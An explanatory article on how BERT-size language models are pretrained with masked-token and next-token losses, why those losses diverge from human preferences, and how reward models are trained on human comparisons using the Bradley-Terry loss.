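# Human comparisons and BERT-size language models: why pretraining losses do not measure what people prefer

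## What BERT and its relatives are trained to predict

BERT is a neural network that turns text into numbers, which other software can then use to sort, search or compare documents. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018). The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. The transformer is the network design that most language models still use. Training has two stages. Pretraining sets the network's internal numbers through a prediction exercise on billions of words of ordinary, unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adjusts those numbers on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one job, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

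Developers can also train language models on people's judgements of which of two texts is better, as chatbot makers commonly do. Pretraining doesn't use these judgements, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing exactly what the prediction task measures.

BERT works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word is one token, while a rarer word splits into several, as when "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The base version of BERT assigns each token a vector (a list of 768 numbers) and passes the vectors through 12 layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens. This version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern the mixing, and the large version has 340 million.

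BERT and its relatives are encoders. They output a vector for each token, computed from the text on both sides of it. A generator, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, computes each vector only from the text to the left, so it can generate text one token at a time.

### Filling in blanks

The pretraining corpus held 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, cut into sequences of at most 512 tokens. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, or about 77 in a full one. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token, which serves as a blank, replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy". If the program picks "hairy", the network must always predict that word, but the input varies. It is usually "my dog is" followed by a blank, and occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original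 sentence.

BERT uses the 80/10/10 split because blanks never occur in fine-tuning, and a network that had only made predictions at blanks might produce poor vectors for ordinary words. The split made little difference after fine-tuning on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT scored 84.2% with the split and 84.3% with blanks alone. The gap was wider, at 94.9 with the split and 94.0 with blanks alone, when the researchers froze BERT's vectors and used them to find names in text.

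At each picked position the network's last step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct token received. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. The masked language modelling loss is the average over the *m* picked positions:

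*L* = −(1/*m*) Σ log *p*(correct token | altered text)

After each batch of sequences, the training algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower *L*. BERT's training used a million batches. On text outside the training set, a network with BERT-base's shape reached a final loss of about 1.38, and one with BERT-large's shape reached about 1.17. These losses mean that the correct token typically received a probability of about 0.25 and 0.31, respectively.

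BERT had a second pretraining task, which was to predict whether one passage followed another in the corpus. In half of the inputs the second passage did follow the first, and in the other half it was a random passage from elsewhere. For example, "The man went to the store" might be paired with "he bought a gallon of milk" or with a line about penguins being flightless birds. The network computed the probability that the passages belonged together from the vector of a special token at the start of the input. The loss was again cross-entropy, and training minimised the sum of the two tasks' losses. BERT reached 97 to 98% accuracy on this second task.

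The value of next-sentence prediction is doubtful. When Devlin and colleagues left it out, accuracy on one question-answering test fell from 88.4% to 84.9%, but later work did not confirm the benefit. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) dropped the task from ModernBERT, an updated encoder, because it added computation without improving results. They also raised the share of hidden tokens to 30%. The best share may depend on how the model will be used. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) found that hiding 6% gave the best classification scores and hiding 50% gave the best document search.

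Other encoders replace blank-filling with a different task, such as replaced-token detection. A small helper network fills the blanks with plausible words, and the main network predicts whether each token is original or a substitute. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main task but still prepares the helper's input with BERT's 80/10/10 split.

### The same sentence from left to right

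GPT-type models learn by predicting the next token. The network assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is again the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. The table compares the two tasks on the sentence "my dog is hairy". The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

| Correct token | Next-token model has | Probability | Loss | Masked model has | Probability | Loss |
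|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| my | nothing | 0.05 | 3.0 | ____ dog is hairy | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| dog | my | 0.02 | 3.9 | my ____ is hairy | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| is | my dog | 0.25 | 1.4 | my dog ____ hairy | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| hairy | my dog is | 0.01 | 4.6 | my dog is ____ | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Sum | | | 12.9 | | | 7.5 |

The next-token model's loss on this sentence is 12.9 divided by 4, or about 3.2. BERT's training loss would come only from whichever token the program picked and hid. If that were just "dog", the loss would be 1.6. BERT's figures are lower in the first three rows because it also uses the words to the right. Many nouns can follow "my", but fewer of them also fit with "is hairy". In the last row there is nothing to the right, so both models predict from the same words.

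Context from both sides helps a great deal with some tasks. Devlin and colleagues trained a masked and a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data, both without the second pretraining task, and then fine-tuned each to mark the answer to a question in a passage. The masked version scored 87.9 and the left-to-right version 77.8. But masked models learn more slowly, because only 15% of the tokens in a batch contribute to the loss, whereas a next-token model learns from practically all of them.

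### Scoring a whole text

A next-token model gives the probability of a complete text directly. By the chain rule of probability, this is the product of the conditional probabilities, here 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0000025. Its natural logarithm is −12.9, the sum in the table with its sign reversed. The model can therefore rank any two texts by the probability it assigns them.

A masked model offers no such product. Each of its probabilities takes the rest of the sentence as given, and multiplying them uses every word twice over, once as the thing to predict and again as evidence for its neighbours. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested a stand-in, the pseudo-log-likelihood. One makes a copy of the text for each token, hides that token in its copy, takes the log probability of the correct answer, and adds up the results:

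PLL(text) = Σ log *p*(token *t* | all the other tokens)

For "my dog is hairy" this gives −7.5. The next-token model's figure is on a different scale, so the comparison does not show that the masked model finds the sentence more probable. In "Burkina Faso", for example, a left-to-right model gives the first word a low probability, because it is rare, and the second a probability close to 1. Under the stand-in, both words get high probabilities, because each is easy to predict from the other.

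BERT's scores work well enough for ranking sentences, though. Salazar and colleagues took 100 candidate transcripts of each recording from a speech recogniser and used language models to help choose among them. On clean recordings, the recogniser alone got 7.26% of words wrong. The error rate fell to 5.64% with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and to 5.41% with BERT-base, although BERT had learned from less text. The same GPT-2 model beat BERT at choosing among translations into English, by about a tenth of a point on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality.

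The method needs one pass through the network per token, and it overestimates the probability of rare words that are split into pieces. If "flight" is hidden and "less" remains visible, for example, the visible piece makes the hidden one much easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder method, computing the score with one blank and with six and keeping the better result for each task, which can raise the reported figures but never lower them. Comparing masked scores across papers therefore requires checking how each paper computed them.

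### Size, and what these encoders do now

BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, looks small now, but the largest transformer that Devlin and colleagues could find in earlier work had 235 million, and in 2018 they wrote of "extreme model sizes". In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) define a large language model as any encoder or generator pretrained without labels on a large internet corpus, and they count BERT among the first. Usage still varies. Warner and colleagues reserve "large language model" for generators such as GPT and Llama, while *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) lists ModernBERT, at 395 million parameters, under the heading "Encoder-only LLMs".

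BERT-scale here means roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters. By convention, a "base" encoder has under 150 million and a "large" one has between 300 and 500 million. The smaller versions of GPT-2, at 117 and 345 million, fall in the same range, so researchers can compare encoders and generators of similar size.

Size here means the number of parameters; the amount of training text has grown far more. BERT made about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, while ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens. In the original BERT experiments, as the networks grew from 3 layers to 24, the masked loss fell and results after fine-tuning improved. But when Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, scores after fine-tuning levelled off at 1 to 2 trillion while the loss kept falling. Extra parameters also bring diminishing returns. Shtopko and colleagues cite a family of encoders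 in which each doubling between 17 and 68 million parameters added about four points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Going from 400 million to 1 billion added only 0.8.

To use an encoder for a particular task, a developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. For a two-way choice, BERT-base needs only 1,536 new weights on top of its 110 million parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a few thousand examples are usually needed. Pretraining took Devlin and colleagues four days on several of Google's cloud processors, but they could then reproduce any of their fine-tuning results within an hour on one.

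Encoders remain in use because they take little compute to run. Shtopko and colleagues call them "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing). Much of their work is search. An encoder turns each document and each query into a vector, and software fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's, often to give a chatbot material for its answer. In late 2024, by Warner and colleagues' count, more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, were encoders for search. Encoders also pick out names in text, flag toxic requests before they reach a chatbot, and filter the web pages used to pretrain larger models. *Ettin*, as summarised in *NeoMME* (2026), compared encoders and generators with matched designs and data, and found encoders better at classification and search and generators better at producing text.

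Some encoders now assess text written by generative models. The encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) checks a model's answer against a reference answer and does this as well as much larger models. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) fine-tunes encoders of about 400 million parameters as reward models, which are meant to give higher scores to the texts people prefer. Training a reward model requires data on people's preferences, which pretraining lacks.

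### What a human comparison is

A human comparison is a person's judgement of which of two or more texts is better for a given input. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on worn shoes. One reply is "No refunds on worn shoes." The other is "I'm sorry, we can't refund shoes after wear, but we can repair them." If a reader picks the second, the record consists of the request, the two replies and the choice. According to Kirk and colleagues, raters usually compare two texts, though some studies use four and one uses as many as nine. They also report that most studies don't let raters answer that all the texts are bad. One reason to collect choices instead of scores is that people tend to be better at comparing answers than at grading them, according to *Preference learning* (Hsu, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Columbia University.

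Neither the masked loss nor the next-token loss uses judgements of this sort. In both, the correct answer is the token that appeared at that position in the corpus, and BERT's second task takes its answer from the order of the passages. People chose books and Wikipedia over other sources, which was a judgement of a kind, but that choice doesn't rank one reply to the customer with the shoes above another. If both replies appeared in the corpus, the training program would hide words in each at the same rate, and the loss would weight every hidden word equally.

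## The case that pretraining losses measure the wrong thing

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a generator trained on human comparisons, makes this case most plainly. The researchers write that large generators make up facts, produce biased or toxic text and often ignore what the user asked for, and they trace these faults to the training objective. They call the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They add that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what users want.

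Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had made the same complaint about fine-tuning in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Developers usually build a summariser by fine-tuning a generator to make human-written summaries as probable as possible, token by token, as in pretraining, but they want summaries that people judge to be good. The complaint applies more strongly to pretraining, which uses the same loss on text that nobody picked as an example of good work.

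Two different objectives can still favour the same model. If the models that predicted text best also wrote the replies that people liked best, the mismatch would not matter in practice. The case therefore depends on why, and how often, the two objectives favour different models.

### A perfect model of an imperfect corpus

Let P(x) be the probability of drawing the text x from the source of the corpus, and let Q(x) be the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss on a whole text, or cross-entropy, is

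*H*(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Adding and subtracting Σ P(x) log P(x) splits it into two parts:

*H*(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the corpus, which measures how unpredictable its text is. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The right-hand sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the corpus to the model. It is never negative, because log *t* never exceeds *t* − 1, and it is zero only when Q(x) equals P(x) for every text.

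Training can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those of the corpus. A model with the lowest possible loss would write falsehoods, insults and clumsy sentences as often as these appear in its training corpus. The quality of a text affects the loss only through how often people write such texts.

Suppose a corpus gives the capital of Australia as Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time. A model that assigns the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) at that word. That loss is the lowest possible, but the model names the wrong city three times in ten. A model that assigns Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 is almost always right, but its expected loss is 1.39 nats. The difference of 0.78 nats is the second model's KL divergence from the corpus, and further training on that corpus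 would reduce it by making the model wrong more often.

BERT's masked loss splits in the same way at each blank, where P is the distribution of tokens that fill the blank in texts with the same visible words. A perfect masked model would give Sydney a probability of 0.3. Because P depends on the visible words, a perfect model would be more accurate after an encyclopaedic opening if Canberra fills the blank more reliably in the corpus's encyclopaedias than in its chat forums. This is one reason some researchers see prompting as a remedy.

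Real models never reach the minimum, and nobody knows the entropy of real text, so BERT-large's final loss of about 1.17 does not show how far it was from that minimum. But small generators do pick up the faults of their training text. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pretrained a generator with 90 million parameters on Reddit discussions, then ran a classifier for unsafe language over replies to Reddit threads. It flagged 18.5% of people's replies and 17.8% of the model's. When they counted banned words instead, the rates were 12.9% for people and 4.4% for the model. In politer conversations between crowd workers, the classifier flagged 3.8% of human replies and 12.1% of the model's, which suggests that the model still used unsafe language learned from Reddit.

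### Why the loss and people's judgements diverge

Stiennon and colleagues give three causes of the mismatch. One is that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the human writer. In both cases, the loss depends only on the probability of the token that the human wrote.

An example with numbers, again invented, shows the effect on a ranking of texts. A man writes in an online post that his friend Daniel crashed his car and refuses to pay. The table lists three summaries of the post and how much higher the total loss of each is than that of the plain, accurate version.

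| Summary | Accurate? | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| My friend Daniel crashed my car and won't pay. | Yes | 0 |
| My friend David crashed my car and won't pay. | No | 2 (one wrong name) |
| My mate Daniel wrote off my motor and declines to cough up. | Yes | 4 (0.5 on each of 8 unusual tokens) |

The false summary has a log-probability 2 nats higher than the oddly worded true one, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable. Someone who had read the post and cared about accuracy would choose the true one.

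The ranking depends on the size of the penalty for the wrong name. A penalty of 2 nats means the model gives "David" about 1/7 the probability of "Daniel". A model that followed the post more closely might give "David" less than 1/55 the probability of "Daniel". The penalty would then exceed 4 nats, and the true summary would rank higher. A model with a lower loss can therefore avoid this mistake, but it would still penalize "motor", because people write "car" more often. And if a falsehood is common in the corpus, as with Sydney, even a perfect model would penalize it only slightly.

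Another cause is that the loss pushes the model to spread probability over every example, including the poor ones. Because of the KL divergence, a model that gave zero probability to a bad summary in the training data would have an infinite loss, and one that gave it a very low probability would have a large loss each time it appeared. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) repeat both points in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* as reasons to train on people's judgements instead.

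The remaining cause affects a generator only when it writes. In training, it predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but when it writes, it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. A passage with a mistake in it may be unlike anything in the corpus. The training loss barely reflects this problem. If a generator gives 1% of its probability at every step to tokens that make no sense there, its loss rises by only about 0.01 nats per token. But if it writes 200 tokens by sampling from its probabilities, the chance that none of them is nonsense is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%.

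Stiennon and colleagues were writing about generators, but the first two causes also apply to encoders such as BERT. The masked loss weights every hidden token equally, whether it is a name or a synonym, and the predicted probabilities reflect both the good and the bad text in the corpus. A ranking by pseudo-log-likelihood can therefore go wrong in the same way as the ranking in the table, though the penalties would differ because each unusual word makes its neighbours easier to predict. BERT does not generate text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The closest equivalent is the mask token, which is used in pretraining but never occurs in fine-tuning.

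The practical damage is also smaller for an encoder, because developers rarely use the words BERT predicts for the blanks. They use its vectors, and fine-tuning can adjust the network to the differences that matter for the task. A network whose probabilities rank two summaries wrongly may still have vectors that tell "Daniel" and "David" apart. Even so, the loss is an uncertain guide to how useful the vectors are, because the encoders that Park and colleagues trained stopped improving on labelled tasks while their loss kept falling.

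### The most probable text is often dull

A generator supplies only probabilities, so developers also need a decoding method, a rule for using those probabilities to choose tokens. If probability measured quality, the best method would be to look for the most probable text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents from outside its training set and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method.

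Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts, here 16, and extends the most probable ones. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and top-40 sampling does the same among the 40 most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95.

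The table gives the perplexity of the resulting texts, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a low figure means probable text. It also gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The last column is a score called HUSE. To compute it, the researchers had 20 people rate how typical each of 200 passages seemed. They then used a classifier to distinguish human from machine text based on these ratings and the model's probabilities. A higher score means the classifier made more errors.

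| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% | |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% | |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% | |
| Top-40 sampling | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

The two methods that look for probable text produced text with a perplexity far below that of human writing, and much of it was repetitive. In one example, beam search, this time with 32 partial texts, was given an opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued it with a sentence that named the same Mexican university over and over. Such loops continue because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next repetition.

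Pure sampling instead produced text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent. One passage about stranded whales included a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens to which the model assigns slightly too much probability. Once a few of them are in the text, the model has to continue from a context that makes little sense, as in the 1% example above.

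Nucleus sampling came closest to human text on perplexity and had the highest HUSE score. This is weaker evidence about what people like than it may seem, because the raters judged how typical a passage was, and a method can score badly on HUSE simply because its output is too probable. Top-*k* and nucleus sampling give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, so both at first scored nearly zero, although people favoured their output. Holtzman and colleagues had to adjust the calculation to correct for this.

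Holtzman and colleagues reject the explanation that beam search merely failed to find better text that the model rated higher still, since human text was much less probable per token than what beam search had already found. They conjecture that the cause lies in language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, so good writing keeps using words that a reader could not have predicted. If that is right, larger models trained with the same loss would not solve the problem.

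Part of the effect can be explained without a theory of conversation. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60, and someone who tossed the coin all day would almost certainly never see 100 in a row. Similarly, the most probable text under a perfect model could be one that people hardly ever write. The dull text that beam search produces is therefore good evidence against ranking finished texts by their probability. It is much weaker evidence against the loss as a way to train models, because every machine-written row of the table came from the same network, GPT-2 Large, with the same training loss.

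In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and Keskar (2020) found that the average loss of generated text falls almost linearly as repetition rises. They also cite reports that people prefer text whose perplexity is neither too high nor too low. They therefore designed a decoding method that keeps perplexity near a chosen value between those extremes.

All this concerns open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable. When the input narrows the choice, as in translation, probable text is often good text. Stiennon and colleagues had their summarisers take the most probable token at each step because this worked better than nucleus sampling. *Optimized Multi-Token Joint Decoding with Auxiliary Model for LLM Inference* (2024) reports that when GPT-3.5-turbo, a much larger OpenAI model, was tested on writing database queries, the queries with the lowest perplexity gave the right result more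 often than those with higher perplexity. That test measures correctness, which people usually want but which is only part of what they compare. Holtzman and colleagues also mention reports of problems in translation when the search for probable text is very thorough.

### Meena, where lower loss did mean better ratings

The best evidence on the other side comes from comparing whole models instead of single texts. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next token in public social media conversations. The researchers trained versions that differed in design, number of layers and length of training, and measured each version's perplexity on conversations outside the training set. Here perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, whereas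 Holtzman and colleagues used it to measure the probability a model assigns to its own output.

Crowd workers then judged whether each reply was sensible, meaning that it made sense in context, and whether it was specific, meaning that it would not fit just any conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis" but not a specific one. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the average of the percentages of replies judged sensible and specific. Specificity is included to stop evasive bots from scoring well. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was sensible 70% of the time, more often than Microsoft's chatbot with 762 million parameters.

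SSA rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in SSA when people chatted freely with the models, and 94% when the models replied to 1,477 fixed contexts. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to one another. The result surprised Adiwardana and colleagues because earlier automatic measures had matched human ratings poorly. They concluded that better prediction alone might bring a chatbot to human level.

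This is a serious objection to the claim that pretraining loss has little to do with what people value. But it rests on one family of models, one dataset and one decoding method, which drew 20 samples for each reply and kept the most probable. Changing the decoding method changed the ratings but not the loss. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens, with a slightly different temperature, raised SSA from 72% to 74%. Adding a rule that removed repetitive replies then raised it to 79%. Together these changes closed half the gap to the human score without further training.

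Choosing more probable samples helps only up to a point. Keeping the most probable of 20 samples raised SSA by about 10 points over using a single sample, but keeping the most probable of 400 made replies less sensible than choosing from 20. With beam search, the top answer to "Why do you like the ocean?" was "Why don't you like the ocean?"

Roller and colleagues at Facebook compared their chatbots with Meena by showing crowd workers two complete conversations and asking which speaker they would rather talk to at length. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model, about Meena's size, tied with Meena at 50% under ordinary beam search. The same model won 75% of the comparisons when the decoding method had to produce at least 20 tokens per reply, which roughly doubled the length of its replies. Even their 90-million-parameter model won 61% after fine-tuning on conversations that displayed personality,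 knowledge and empathy.

They also found a case in which people preferred the model with the higher loss. Their model of 9.4 billion parameters had a lower perplexity on Reddit text than the one of 2.7 billion, at 12.2 against 13.3. Yet it won only 67% of its comparisons with Meena, and it lost to the smaller model by 44% to 56% when people compared the two directly. The two models did equally well against Meena when people judged which speaker sounded more human.

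One narrow result between two models with similar perplexities does not overturn a correlation across many models. Roller and colleagues say only that the relation "is not straightforward". The effect of decoding is much larger, but the raters saw only one short conversation per chatbot in each comparison. They could not notice, for instance, that the winning chatbot had used the words "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations. People used them 6 times in the same number of utterances.

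The split between entropy and KL divergence suggests where Meena's correlation should hold. Crowd workers judge 97% of replies in conversations between people to be sensible, so a model that imitates people more closely should make more sense. But closer imitation should improve a quality much less if the corpus often lacks it.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) provide a rough test in *LaMDA*, the paper on Google's next chatbot. They pretrained models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on public conversations and web pages. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models generally gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies. They also made more factual claims that raters could verify, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more uncommon facts. Safety barely improved with size, as judged by crowd workers who were asked whether each reply broke a set of rules against harm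 and unfair bias. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate its corpus, and theirs contained both safe and unsafe text.

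## The case for training on human comparisons, and how it is done

If pretraining losses don't measure quality, the obvious remedy is to ask people to judge it and train on their answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as using these judgements to select among the knowledge and abilities a model gained in pretraining.

For many goals, nobody knows how to write a formula that could replace asking people, even though a formula would be cheaper. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The formula would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Summaries are also hard to score this way. The usual formula, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases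 that a summary shares with a human-written one, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it can match people's preferences poorly. People can sometimes demonstrate what they want instead, but they can't show a robot with a very different body how to do a backflip, even though they can recognise one.

Christiano and colleagues therefore asked contractors to watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and pick the better clip. One neural network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score. Another controlled the robot and learned by trial and error to raise that score, which is a form of reinforcement learning. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the task's real reward. The researchers also taught a robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons of their own, which took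 them less than an hour. Having a person score every attempt would have been far too expensive, because the robot needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With the learned score, a person judges less than 1% of what the robot does.

Two years later, several of the same researchers applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They also trained a model using an existing classifier, built from product reviews, to measure how happy the writing was, but raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons for 77% of the story openings. Stiennon and colleagues then used the method to train larger models to summarise, and Ouyang and colleagues used it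 to train models to follow instructions. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Why comparisons instead of ratings

A rating seems to give more information than a comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that a score out of 100 can take 100 values, whereas a choice between two texts is a single bit. A developer can turn ratings into comparisons by sorting them, but can't recover ratings from comparisons.

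Ziegler and colleagues first used ratings from 1 to 10, but later abandoned them. Good raters often used the scale differently. Suppose Ana rates two replies 6 and 8, while Ben rates them 3 and 4. Both prefer the second reply, but if only Ana rates the first and only Ben rates the second, the first scores higher, 6 to 4. The developer would have to estimate each rater's habits and correct for them. Ratings also drifted during training, because raters adjusted their standards as the model's writing changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks by always giving scores in that range.

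This report of practical experience gives no figures, but studies in other fields have measured similar effects. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated how attractive designs or images were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared pairs. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.77 for comparisons of computer-generated gestures and 0.62 for ratings of them. Language models that act as judges show a similar gap. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the verdicts of two such judges correlated at 0.71 when they compared texts directly and at 0.36 when they scored texts separately. If ratings are that much noisier, the extra information they hold in principle may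 be of little use.

The evidence from translation is less favourable to comparisons. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), people who tried both tasks found comparing only slightly easier than rating, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease. They struggled to choose between two translations with similar faults. A tie also doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are bad. Developers can correct ratings for a rater's habits but can't do the same for comparisons, so one rater's biases may do more damage in comparisons.

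Christiano and colleagues found that learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, while neither was consistently better on the games. The experiment did not test people's consistency, because a program supplied both the comparisons and the scores without error. The researchers think comparisons helped because the robots' rewards varied widely in scale, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict.

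People often disagree in these comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two raters agreed on 38% of the happy story continuations and 46% of the Reddit summaries. Even two of the researchers, who knew what they wanted, agreed only about 60% of the time. A model of people's choices therefore has to predict the probability of each choice.

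### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is a pretrained network with a new last layer. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the layer that outputs GPT-2's token probabilities with one that computes a single score, a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers in its input vector. The new weights start at random values. The rest of the network starts with its pretrained parameters, because judging a text requires understanding it.

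To score a reply, the developer feeds the network the request *x* followed by the reply *y*. In a generator, only the last token's vector depends on the whole text, so the new layer normally computes the score *r*(*x*, *y*) from that vector. The network then scores the other reply to *x* in the same way.

A rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two scores to a person's choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂ is

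*p*(*y*₁ preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)] = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*)) is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the probability that one beats the other. Some researchers doubt that people's preferences fit the rule, but most reward models rely on it.

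If *y*_w is the reply that the person chose and *y*_l is the one they rejected, the loss is

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

Suppose the customer with the worn shoes could get a polite refusal, which the reward model scores at 1.2, or a curt one, which it scores at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the polite reply is σ(1), or 0.73. If the person prefers it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the curt reply, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to widen the gap between the scores in the first case and narrow it in the second. The gradient with respect to the gap is almost three times as large in the second case, because the prediction was wrong.

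This is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, except that the correct answer is a person's choice instead of a token in a corpus. It is again lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If 73% of raters prefer the polite reply, the loss is lowest when its score is 1 higher than the other reply's, and if 95% prefer it, when its score is about 2.9 higher. The difference in score therefore reflects how reliably people choose one reply over the other, which may not match how much better they think it is.

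*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a request leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability of 0.73. A reward model trained this way can predict which of two replies people will prefer, but its scores have no fixed zero, so a high score doesn't show that a reply is good. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but only to keep their size stable.

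Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for careless answers. They assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, even when the difference is clear. The probability for a score difference of 1 then falls from 0.73 to 0.71, and no prediction can rise above 0.95. Without this assumption, one careless answer on an easy pair could cause a very large loss.

### Choosing among four texts

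Reading a long post takes time, so Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four texts for each input instead of two. If *b* is the text that the rater picks, the loss becomes

*L* = −log [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*_b)) / Σ exp(*r*(*x*, *y*_i))]

where the sum runs over all four texts. With two texts, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Minimising that version would make the rater's choice less probable, so the omission is evidently a misprint.

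Suppose the four replies to the customer are rude, curt, polite, and polite with an offer of repair, and their scores are −0.8, 0.2, 1.2 and 3.2. The predicted probabilities are then 0.02, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.83. The loss is 0.19 if the rater picks the offer of repair and 2.19 if the rater picks the plain polite refusal.

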